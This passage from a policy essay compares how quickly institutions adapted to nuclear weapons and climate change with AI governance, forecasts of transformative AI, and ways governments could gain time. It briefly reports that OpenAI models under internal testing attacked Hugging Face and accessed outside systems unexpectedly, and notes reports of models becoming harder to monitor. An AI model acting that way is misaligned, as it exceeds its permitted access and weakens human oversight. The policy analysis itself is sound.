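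The incidents do seem to have changed what politicians talk about. In November, a cross-party group of House members launched an AI caucus to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cites the Hugging Face attack in arguing for international rules. The accord companies have agreed to announce by the end of December how they will stop models from accessing outside systems "in unexpected ways," which is clearly a response to the July attack.

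Other events that look like responses to the attack were already under way before it. The Commission's new powers began days after the attack, but lawmakers had set that date in 2024. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act too soon after the attack to have written much of it in response. The attack is more likely to have influenced their later disagreement over incident reporting.

The election is weak evidence too. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills. A September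 poll by AP and the research centre NORC asked about AI itself, and 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast. A single poll cannot show whether the July attack changed anyone's mind.

So far the incidents have led to attention, questions from regulators and voluntary promises, but no new binding rules. Most focusing events lead to nothing more, but it is too early to judge these. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. To pass as quickly, an AI law would need to be enacted by December 2027, or by July 2027 to match the Atomic Energy Act. If no law has passed by the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that the incidents had much effect beyond alarming people.

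One visible harm produced a rule quickly. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. European lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make such images to the bill that postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

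The ban had advantages that the high-risk duties lacked. Victims could describe what had happened to them, hardly anyone would defend the product in public, and most AI companies earned little from it. The ban is also a simple prohibition, while employers need technical standards before they can follow the high-risk rules. The case suggests that visible harm speeds up a rule mainly when the rule also costs companies little to follow.

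### The case for the nuclear pace

The table counts calendar years from the demonstration in each case, which was Hiroshima for nuclear weapons, the summer of 1988 for climate change and ChatGPT for AI. It lists the first national rule and the first international limits separately because they took very different amounts of time in the earlier comparison of the four dangers.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
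|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First national rule | 1 | 2 (Finland's carbon tax) | 1 (China) |
| First international limits | 18 | 17 | None after 4 |
| Capacity | 4 | 18 | Only partial after 4 |
| Integration | 5 | 34 | Only partial after 4 |

The first two rows fit both the nuclear pace and the climate pace, because governments created a body and passed a first national rule within two years in all three cases. In the third row, the nuclear and climate cases are almost identical, and AI has not reached that step yet. The EU's law binds 27 countries, but the United States and China, which lead AI development, have agreed no limits with each other.

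Nuclear weapons and climate change differ only in capacity and integration, and on those two measures the best evidence that AI fits the nuclear pace comes from the armed forces. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone images, in 2017. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a hub that gives its staff generative AI, and in July 2026 it gave a contractor an $821 million order for work on its shared data system, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. These steps seem to show both capacity and integration less than five years after ChatGPT's release. But much of what they relied on existed before ChatGPT, just as much of what the Atomic Energy Commission relied on existed before Hiroshima.

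The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The office's programmes stayed the same, so this change deserves less credit as adaptation, although a count of new names would include it.

A stronger version of the case is that the five years do not end until 30 November 2027, when the new Congress will have had most of a year to legislate. The Associated Press quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, as more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago, because the public is engaged and states are adding pressure. But a law passed in late 2027 would set rules without providing the capacity to carry them out, because, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, it would have no working organisation to transfer.

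Oversight capacity may also be harder to maintain for AI than it was for the bomb. The system that detected fallout from the Soviet test kept working because later bombs also left radioactive dust. Purser says that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful, and the European Commission has asked companies about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Zaidi and Dafoe expected something like this because AI systems, unlike bombs and reactors, are complex and adapt. An agency that was good at testing the models of 2024 would have to keep learning to be equally good at testing newer ones.

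### The case for the climate pace

AI policy most clearly resembles climate policy in how governments have weakened or delayed rules. Biden's executive order on AI lasted 15 months. Colorado replaced its AI law before it applied, just as the SEC's climate rule never took effect. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in the same year that it cut back its sustainability reporting law for companies, and lawmakers cited competitiveness and administrative burden for both changes.

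The accord also resembles the early years of climate disclosure, when companies followed only the recommendations they liked. It might do better because it involves six companies and sets dates, but the public will learn little if the auditors' reports stay private.

Thirty years is still probably too long for AI. Several delays in climate policy came from steps that had to happen in order, and AI regulators face fewer such steps. Employers already use AI to choose staff, and laws against discrimination already apply to them. The EU's timetable would bring high-risk uses under its rules in five to six years, and two more 16-month delays would still put the deadline before 2031. The exemption for older systems will delay full integration beyond that, perhaps by several years, but AI products change quickly enough that few employers will still be using a 2027 version in 2040.

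Political reversal could stretch the process to decades. Each postponement so far has come when a government decided that the rules would hurt its companies in a race, and military and commercial rivalry gives governments that reason every year. Military rivalry was less of a factor in climate policy.

### A split between security and the wider economy

A third answer is that security bodies will move at roughly the nuclear pace while the rest of the economy moves more slowly. This fits the dates best. American security agencies had chip controls in place before ChatGPT was released and are adopting AI throughout the armed forces, while the EU's rules for employers and lenders are officially still a year away. The Super Intelligence Force also fits, since the head of American intelligence leads it and its stated aim is to keep the country ahead.

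But the split does not exactly follow the line between security agencies and others, as the record on chips shows. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US officials suspected a former executive of a large Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week after that it blacklisted the customer, which its agents had investigated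 for months before handing the case to the Justice Department.

The department could therefore write a rule in under three weeks, but it had loosened the controls while the industry was lobbying for sales. How quickly it acted depended on whether anyone powerful stood to lose, and on a scandal that made the loss easier to impose. The same was true of nuclear weapons. Presidents built the arsenal in a few years but took 17 years to order locks on weapons in Europe, though the security establishment was responsible for both.

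The better distinction is between using AI or denying it to an enemy, which governments do quickly, and restraining their own companies and armed forces, which they do slowly. Rules on military use of AI would then come slowly, despite the money and staff the Pentagon has for other work. The European ban on sexualised images is a partial exception, since it restrained companies quickly but cost most of them very little.

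On this reading, premise 4 has to be split into two premises, one for each kind of task, and the usual argument uses the wrong one. Optimists cite the bomb to predict that governments will soon have AI under control, but what governments did quickly was mostly to acquire the weapon. The institutions that would make AI safer are more like the limits on nuclear weapons, which came slowly. Limits that needed no agreement with a rival, or that followed a clear accident, took between 7 and 17 years. Counted from ChatGPT's release, that range runs from about 2029 to 2039. It is based on very few cases, and a serious AI accident or a determined Congress could shorten it.

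## Whether institutions can adapt before transformative AI arrives

If governments limit AI as quickly as they adopted the faster limits on nuclear technology, they will do so between about 2029 and 2039. Forecasts for the arrival of very capable AI run from 2027 to 2050, so those limits could come anywhere from a decade too late to two decades early.

### What each forecast measures

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its main milestone has been the "automated coder," AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Each forecaster gives a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late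 2029 to mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027, while his colleague Brendan Halstead chose January 2029 and Eli Lifland chose January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). All three assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. Let *u* be how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. With no help from AI, *u* is 1, so the group tracks *u* − 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady interval. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. This means *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026.

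The estimated date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Surveys of staff at Anthropic suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI sped up programmers in a study by between 4% and 20%. If the calculation starts from 4% and keeps the 5-month doubling time, the date moves to spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

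In November the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because of a second METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they drew on test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 people. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

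Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling if the effects of the causes multiply together. In August even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

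The group ran several calculations, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their rough agreement offers limited reassurance, because most of them start from Anthropic's own figures or METR's reading of them, and METR's study has serious limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

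Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the results, told readers that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A forecaster who sees a result they thought 4% likely should doubt the measurement as well as the forecast, but the AI Futures group mostly changed the forecast. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He quotes Lifland saying his own median for it moved from about 2030 to 2027. A median that can move three years in three months is a poor basis for planning a law, because writing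 the law would take more than three months.

Other forecasters give later dates, for different milestones. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single system will first pass a set of tests that include fooling expert questioners for two hours and assembling a complicated model car. In July 2026 the median answer from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, asks about AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts it surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050. That median assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely, and would be later without the assumption. Both figures are older than METR's study of Anthropic and may have changed since.

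Recent experience counts against the 2050 figure. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a stake in the result, though he also judged his own predictions too slow. Forecasters who were wrong about 18 months of progress could still be right about how long AI will take to beat good professionals in every occupation.

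Forecasters who expect fast AI progress have made mistakes in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating AI research over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. But the group interprets METR's study as showing that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

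None of these milestones is transformative AI, meaning AI that brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. An automated coder could exist inside one company while most of the economy carried on as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, distinguishes AI's capabilities from its deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and it attributes the later date partly to the time that deployment takes. That explanation is probably mistaken, because both survey questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap mostly shows how much the wording of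 the questions matters, and it does not measure how long AI takes to spread.

### Counting the months

The table shows how long after Hiroshima each of the main nuclear milestones came, and applies the same intervals to AI from two starting dates. The first is July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the second is November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The last row shows the climate pace.

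| Milestone | Months | From July 2026 | From November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law (Atomic Energy Act) | 12 | July 2027 | November 2023 |
| Working agency (Atomic Energy Commission) | 17 | December 2027 | April 2024 |
| Defence reorganisation (National Security Act) | 24 | July 2028 | November 2024 |
| Military doctrine (NSC-68) | 56 | March 2031 | July 2027 |
| International agency (IAEA) | 144 | July 2038 | November 2034 |
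| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 295 | February 2051 | June 2047 |
| Integration at the climate pace | 360 | July 2056 | November 2052 |

Comparing the forecasts with these dates shows what governments would have finished in time. The count for 2050 ends in the middle of that year.

| Forecast | Date | Months from July 2026 | Finished by then | Months from November 2022 | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
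| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, August) | November 2027 | 16 | Law | 60 | Law, agency, defence, doctrine |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures, November) | End of 2027 at the latest | 17 | Law and, barely, agency | 61 | Law, agency, defence, doctrine |
| Automated coder (Lifland, August) | January 2030 | 42 | Law, agency, defence | 86 | Law, agency, defence, doctrine |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 75 | Law, agency, defence, doctrine | 119 | Law, agency, defence, doctrine |
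| AI better than top professionals (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 288 | All of those and the international agency | 332 | All of those, the international agency and the treaty |

Counting from July 2026, a government moving at the nuclear pace would pass its law in July 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the first half of 2027, nothing on the list would be finished. If it arrived that December, the law would be five months old and the agency would be in its first weeks, a period the Atomic Energy Commission spent mostly keeping the Army's arrangements running.

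The Metaculus date leaves much more time. The doctrine would be ready 19 months before transformative AI, but the international agency would be almost six years late. Under the 2050 forecast, the agency would have been open for about 12 years, and the treaty would be two to thirteen months late, depending on when in 2050 the AI appeared. Full integration at the climate pace would be late on every forecast in the table, whichever start date one uses.

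Counting from November 2022 adds 44 months. On this count, if transformative AI arrives at any time from November 2027 to October 2032, institutions will have finished all the national steps but neither of the international ones. For the early forecasts, the earlier start turns a nearly complete failure into success at the national level, although institutions act no faster.

If the count starts in 2022, three of the deadlines have already passed. The United States is behind the nuclear pace, which required a law by November 2023, an agency by April 2024 and a defence reorganisation by November 2024. It still has no federal law on advanced AI. The EU's law came into force nine months after the first deadline, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models 28 months after the second. Starting the count in July 2026 avoids the conclusion that the United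 States is behind only because no deadline falls before July 2027. It also assumes that the Hugging Face attack did for AI what Hiroshima did for the bomb, and the response so far gives little reason to think so.

The list of milestones also makes institutional adaptation look faster than it was, because most of the early ones concern making or using the weapon. Kennedy's order to fit locks on weapons in Europe came 202 months after Hiroshima. The same interval starting in July 2026 would end in May 2043, a decade after the Metaculus date.

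Medians don't show how unsure each forecaster is. In August Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A government moving at the nuclear pace would not have passed a law by June 2027, 11 months after the attack on Hugging Face. By October 2070 even a government moving at the climate pace would have finished every step in the table, including integration. Lifland's range is therefore too wide to settle whether institutions can adapt in time. A government that aimed to be ready by a forecaster's median date would, according to that forecast, have an even chance of being late.

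### Whether the milestones would still be useful

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason to distrust any count of this kind by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. On that timeline, scientists discover fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The United Nations, NATO, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

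If AI sped up technology, people would still think, argue and learn at the same speed, and elections and parliamentary terms would keep to the calendar, so the same events would not simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology moves at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

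MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running it grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends multiply the amount of research AI could do by about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and people each contributed 100 units of research in one year, people would contribute about 104 the next year and AI about 2,500. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They accept that fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

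The inequality *s* + *p* ≤ *a* compares the date when institutions finish adapting with the date when AI arrives, but it doesn't account for the need to keep revising rules as technology changes. If technology moves *k* times faster than usual, a rule that would normally stay useful for *L* years stays useful for only *L*/*k* years. Institutions can keep up only if the time *r* they take to revise the rule is at most *L*/*k*.

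Congress overhauled the Atomic Energy Act after eight years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the same amount of change would take less than ten months. The EU AI Act took about four times as long, 39 months, to go from proposal to entry into force. If technology advanced only twice as fast, a comparable law would stay useful for four years, and the EU would finish with nine months to spare. Much of the disagreement about whether institutions can adapt is a disagreement about *k*, the factor by which technology speeds up.

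Even at today's pace of AI progress, a rule about AI may go out of date in less than eight years. The EU's draft AI Act was out of date within 19 months, when ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers could add the missing duties only because they had not yet passed the law.

But some rules become outdated faster than others. Truman's rule that nobody could use an atomic bomb without the president's approval survived the arrival of hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, though Eisenhower weakened it, while the secrecy clauses of the Atomic Energy Act caused trouble within a few years. A rule about who makes a decision may therefore last longer than a rule that describes the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse's objection thus applies more strongly to an AI law based on computing power than to one that establishes who may stop a dangerous experiment.

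Nobody has a single annual rate for how fast institutions adapt that could be compared with the rate at which AI improves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a gap *G*(*t*) between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them, which widens whenever capabilities grow faster. But the paper notes that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the gap is only a shorthand. A widening gap would not prove that control had failed, since safeguards might still be sufficient, and a constant gap might already be unsafe.

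The sceptics' best argument about *k* is that improvement in AI runs into diminishing returns. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI helps to build better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for example, that each gain in AI's research ability led to a further gain one-fifth as large. The gains would add up to 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …, or 1.25 times the original gain. If each gain led to another at least as large, the total would grow without limit.

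Naam wrote this in September 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic, and said he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. A doubling in one company's progress on well-defined tasks is also far short of a tenfold increase in technological progress generally. The doubling is evidence that the loop exists, but only weak evidence of whether it can sustain itself.

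### Whether institutions set the pace of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people who worry that institutions will fall behind misunderstand how technology changes society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. It distinguishes inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because workers have to learn new habits and firms have to reorganise. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

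If they are right, AI cannot transform the economy until institutions have changed, so institutions cannot simply be left behind. Hospitals, courts and employers would determine when transformative AI arrives. Because *a* would then depend on *p*, the inequality would hold almost automatically.

Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. AI companies have come close to having AI write all their code, which many people expected to cause an explosion of new software and make programmers unnecessary. Replying to a chart Anthropic published in September, Narayanan observed that many teams had reached this point and still needed people. They released software somewhat faster, but it was unclear whether users were better off. He distinguishes between giving a task to AI, automating the task, and automating a whole process, and thinks even the last need not make a field progress faster. Anthropic's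 chart showed that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision, and that none of the research was in the highest category of automation. Narayanan expects no sudden jump even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work that connects one task to the next.

He also doubts that more output means more progress. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could worsen the slowdown if everybody uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

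Data from inside the companies point the same way. Many forecasts of rapid progress rely on the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff actually use AI. AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, because real work is messier and test questions need answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies. Both could be right if AI has sped up the parts of research with clear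 answers and left the rest much as before.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, reports another objection to METR's study, that Anthropic's progress reflects its fast-growing spending on computing power. METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. That limits the objection to computing power used for other purposes, such as experiments.

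Even if AI is adopted slowly, governments may still act too late. The institutions that adopt a technology are usually not the ones that limit its dangers. A bank can start using AI to judge loan applications before any regulator has learned how to inspect the system, and an army can adopt it without asking a regulator. Climate change also developed gradually, and governments used little of that time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that AI will not transform society overnight, but this does not mean society's rules will be ready.

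Some dangers also do not depend on adoption. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so how quickly hospitals or schools take up AI did not affect the harm. A company can also automate its own AI research without customers, a regulator's approval or new habits elsewhere. The normal-technology argument therefore gives less reason to expect delay for the superhuman AI researcher than for any other milestone, and this milestone has the earliest date.

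Narayanan largely accepts this exception. He thinks people will remain the bottleneck in most work, and he welcomes this because it gives them enough chances to check what AI is doing. He worries about a closed loop in which AI builds its successor without people, and thinks it would be better to regulate that loop than computing power or superintelligence. The OpenAI employee agrees that companies should not hand over control of their research to AI, and supports laws against it. Both disagree with the more alarming forecasts, but they agree with the AI Futures group that handing AI research over to AI is dangerous.

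They disagree about how close it is and about what will keep people involved. Narayanan's argument assumes that AI can't do the connecting work. If AI becomes able to do it, people will stay involved only if companies choose to keep them or a rule requires it. According to Mother Jones, METR's access to Anthropic still depends on company policy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that adoption would be slow in places, but they worry that slow institutions would have to deal with new weapons, or with a small group gaining extreme power, before they had adjusted to the last change. An AI system could help a few people design a weapon without raising productivity in ordinary firms. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that building a weapon also takes laboratories, materials and practice, which AI does not speed up as much. That answer is stronger for physical weapons than for cyberattacks, since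 one of the year's incidents needed only a software flaw and an internet connection.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) suggests that whether institutions can adapt in time may depend on which effects of AI come first. In what it calls a "silent intelligence explosion," AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, so very powerful systems arrive when institutions have hardly changed. In a "turbocharged economy," AI spreads through business first, and people learn by trial and error to manage systems that work on their own. Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, doubts that the silent version is the most likely, because today's systems already seem close to having large effects and technology seldom advances in one large jump.

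By the end of 2026, the silent version looked less plausible for politics than for law. Public attention had moved ahead of both rules and institutional capacity, as one would expect if adaptation had begun only recently.

All the early forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown of the most advanced research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not. The AI Futures forecasters set aside the possibility of a slowdown, so 2027 would be too early if companies did slow down. Because the date of arrival is partly a political choice, we cannot treat it as a fixed deadline for institutions.

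Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they recommend "may be overtaken by events entirely." Evidence from 2026 suggests that this risk is greatest for the few bodies that oversee AI research. They face the AI Futures dates, and if they adapted only as fast as institutions did to nuclear weapons, they would have just a new law and a new agency by the end of 2027. Employers and financial regulators probably have longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because AI cannot change their work until they adopt it. The extra time would not help them much if a laboratory had already lost control of its AI systems.

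## How institutions could gain time

There are three ways governments could improve their chances of adapting before transformative AI arrives. They could do some of the work before a crisis so that less remains afterwards, speed up their procedures, or slow AI development.

### Preparing before a crisis

In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a plan called "Break the Glass" for buying $500 billion of banks' bad mortgage assets. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and 18 days later Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy such assets. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to put money directly into banks instead, which it could do because the law defined "troubled assets" very loosely. The plan saved time even though it recommended the wrong remedy.

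The London think tank Chatham House compares that crisis with two others and concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, powers and data they needed. In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked the files of about a third of Britain's public hospital trusts. Britain's new cyber security centre worked with private companies to contain it, and the government reformed how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no international body was responsible for handling them. COVID-19 did far more harm than either crisis but led to few lasting international rules. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, and governments blamed each other.

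Three cases chosen for their differences can't prove that preparation caused the different outcomes. The 2008 crisis also hit all the big economies at once, which gave them a shared reason to cooperate that they would not have after an AI accident that hurt one country's companies.

Lawmakers who draft an AI law in advance can settle who makes decisions, what powers they have and where their staff and money come from, but will find it much harder to settle which danger the law should address. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives this difficulty as Anthropic's reason for not seeking stricter laws in 2023 and 2024. The company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know in what form, and feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. It supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents,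 hoping that the evidence would guide later rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block models, and that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

The head of an AI company has an obvious reason to prefer light rules at first, but the EU's experience supports his view. ChatGPT soon made the first draft of the EU's AI Act outdated. The Centre for Future Generations also thinks the law may have been premature, and expects it to be hard to amend.

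Lawmakers can write duties that start when some measurement passes a set level, so they don't have to guess when a danger will arrive. Bank regulators have done this since the financial crisis. They score the largest banks every year on features such as size and ties to other banks, and a bank that scores high enough has to hold more capital and accept closer supervision, without anyone passing a new law. But the extra capital isn't due until about 14 months after regulators publish the scores. Researchers at the European Central Bank also found that at the end of the year, when regulators take the measurements, banks shrink the activities that count towards their scores.

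For AI, the measurement could be the share of a company's AI research that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% for itself in August 2026. Congress could decide now that any company whose share reaches, say, 50% must have outside inspectors on site. The debate would be easier before any company had reached that level. But Anthropic calculates its own figure, so the government would need inspectors there earlier to know whether the company had passed the threshold.

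Governments can also train people before they need them. Under a law in force since February 2025, the EU pays private security firms to be on call to help member states after a major cyberattack, and has set aside €36 million for this over three years. A similar reserve could reinforce the Commission's 36-person unit for evaluating AI models. Reservists would need regular practice on current models, because their knowledge would go out of date quickly. Most qualified people work for AI companies or might want to, so some reservists would be inspecting past or future employers.

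### Which preparations can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the objection that we need to prepare only for the danger of losing control of AI, because very capable AI can help with everything else if people keep control. They agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand is less valuable if AI will soon do it far better, and most work on governing nanotechnology can wait because they expect the technology to arrive late.

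Other preparations can't wait, because the danger may come before AI that is good enough to help with it. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government, and would then control the better AI that came later. Some steps take a fixed time. AI could help diplomats draft a treaty, but governments would still need years to negotiate it, and officials would need time to learn what they were deciding about. Terms of office are fixed as well. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and all the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher fall within it. The president elected in 2028 will serve until January 2033, three months after the Metaculus date.

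MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it would have no reason to agree to share. Even a winner that had already agreed could break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume the deal is binding, but the technology that might make it so, such as AI that enforces treaties, does not exist yet.

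### Faster procedures

Emergency powers let officials act at once and skip some of the usual steps. In 2004 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to authorise unapproved medicines during an emergency. The agency used this power in December 2020 to authorise the first COVID-19 vaccine, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

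The FDA had used the same power that March to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospitalised COVID-19 patients. It had very little evidence for that decision, whereas it authorised the vaccine after seeing results from a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers. The emergency procedure was equally fast in both cases, so the quality of the decision depended on the evidence that officials had at the time. The FDA withdrew the hydroxychloroquine authorisation in June, within eleven weeks of granting it, after trials found that the drug did not help. Few ordinary rules allow a mistake to be corrected that quickly.

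Emergency laws are harder to correct. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised this. Congress had set the section to expire at the end of 2005 but kept extending it until 2020.

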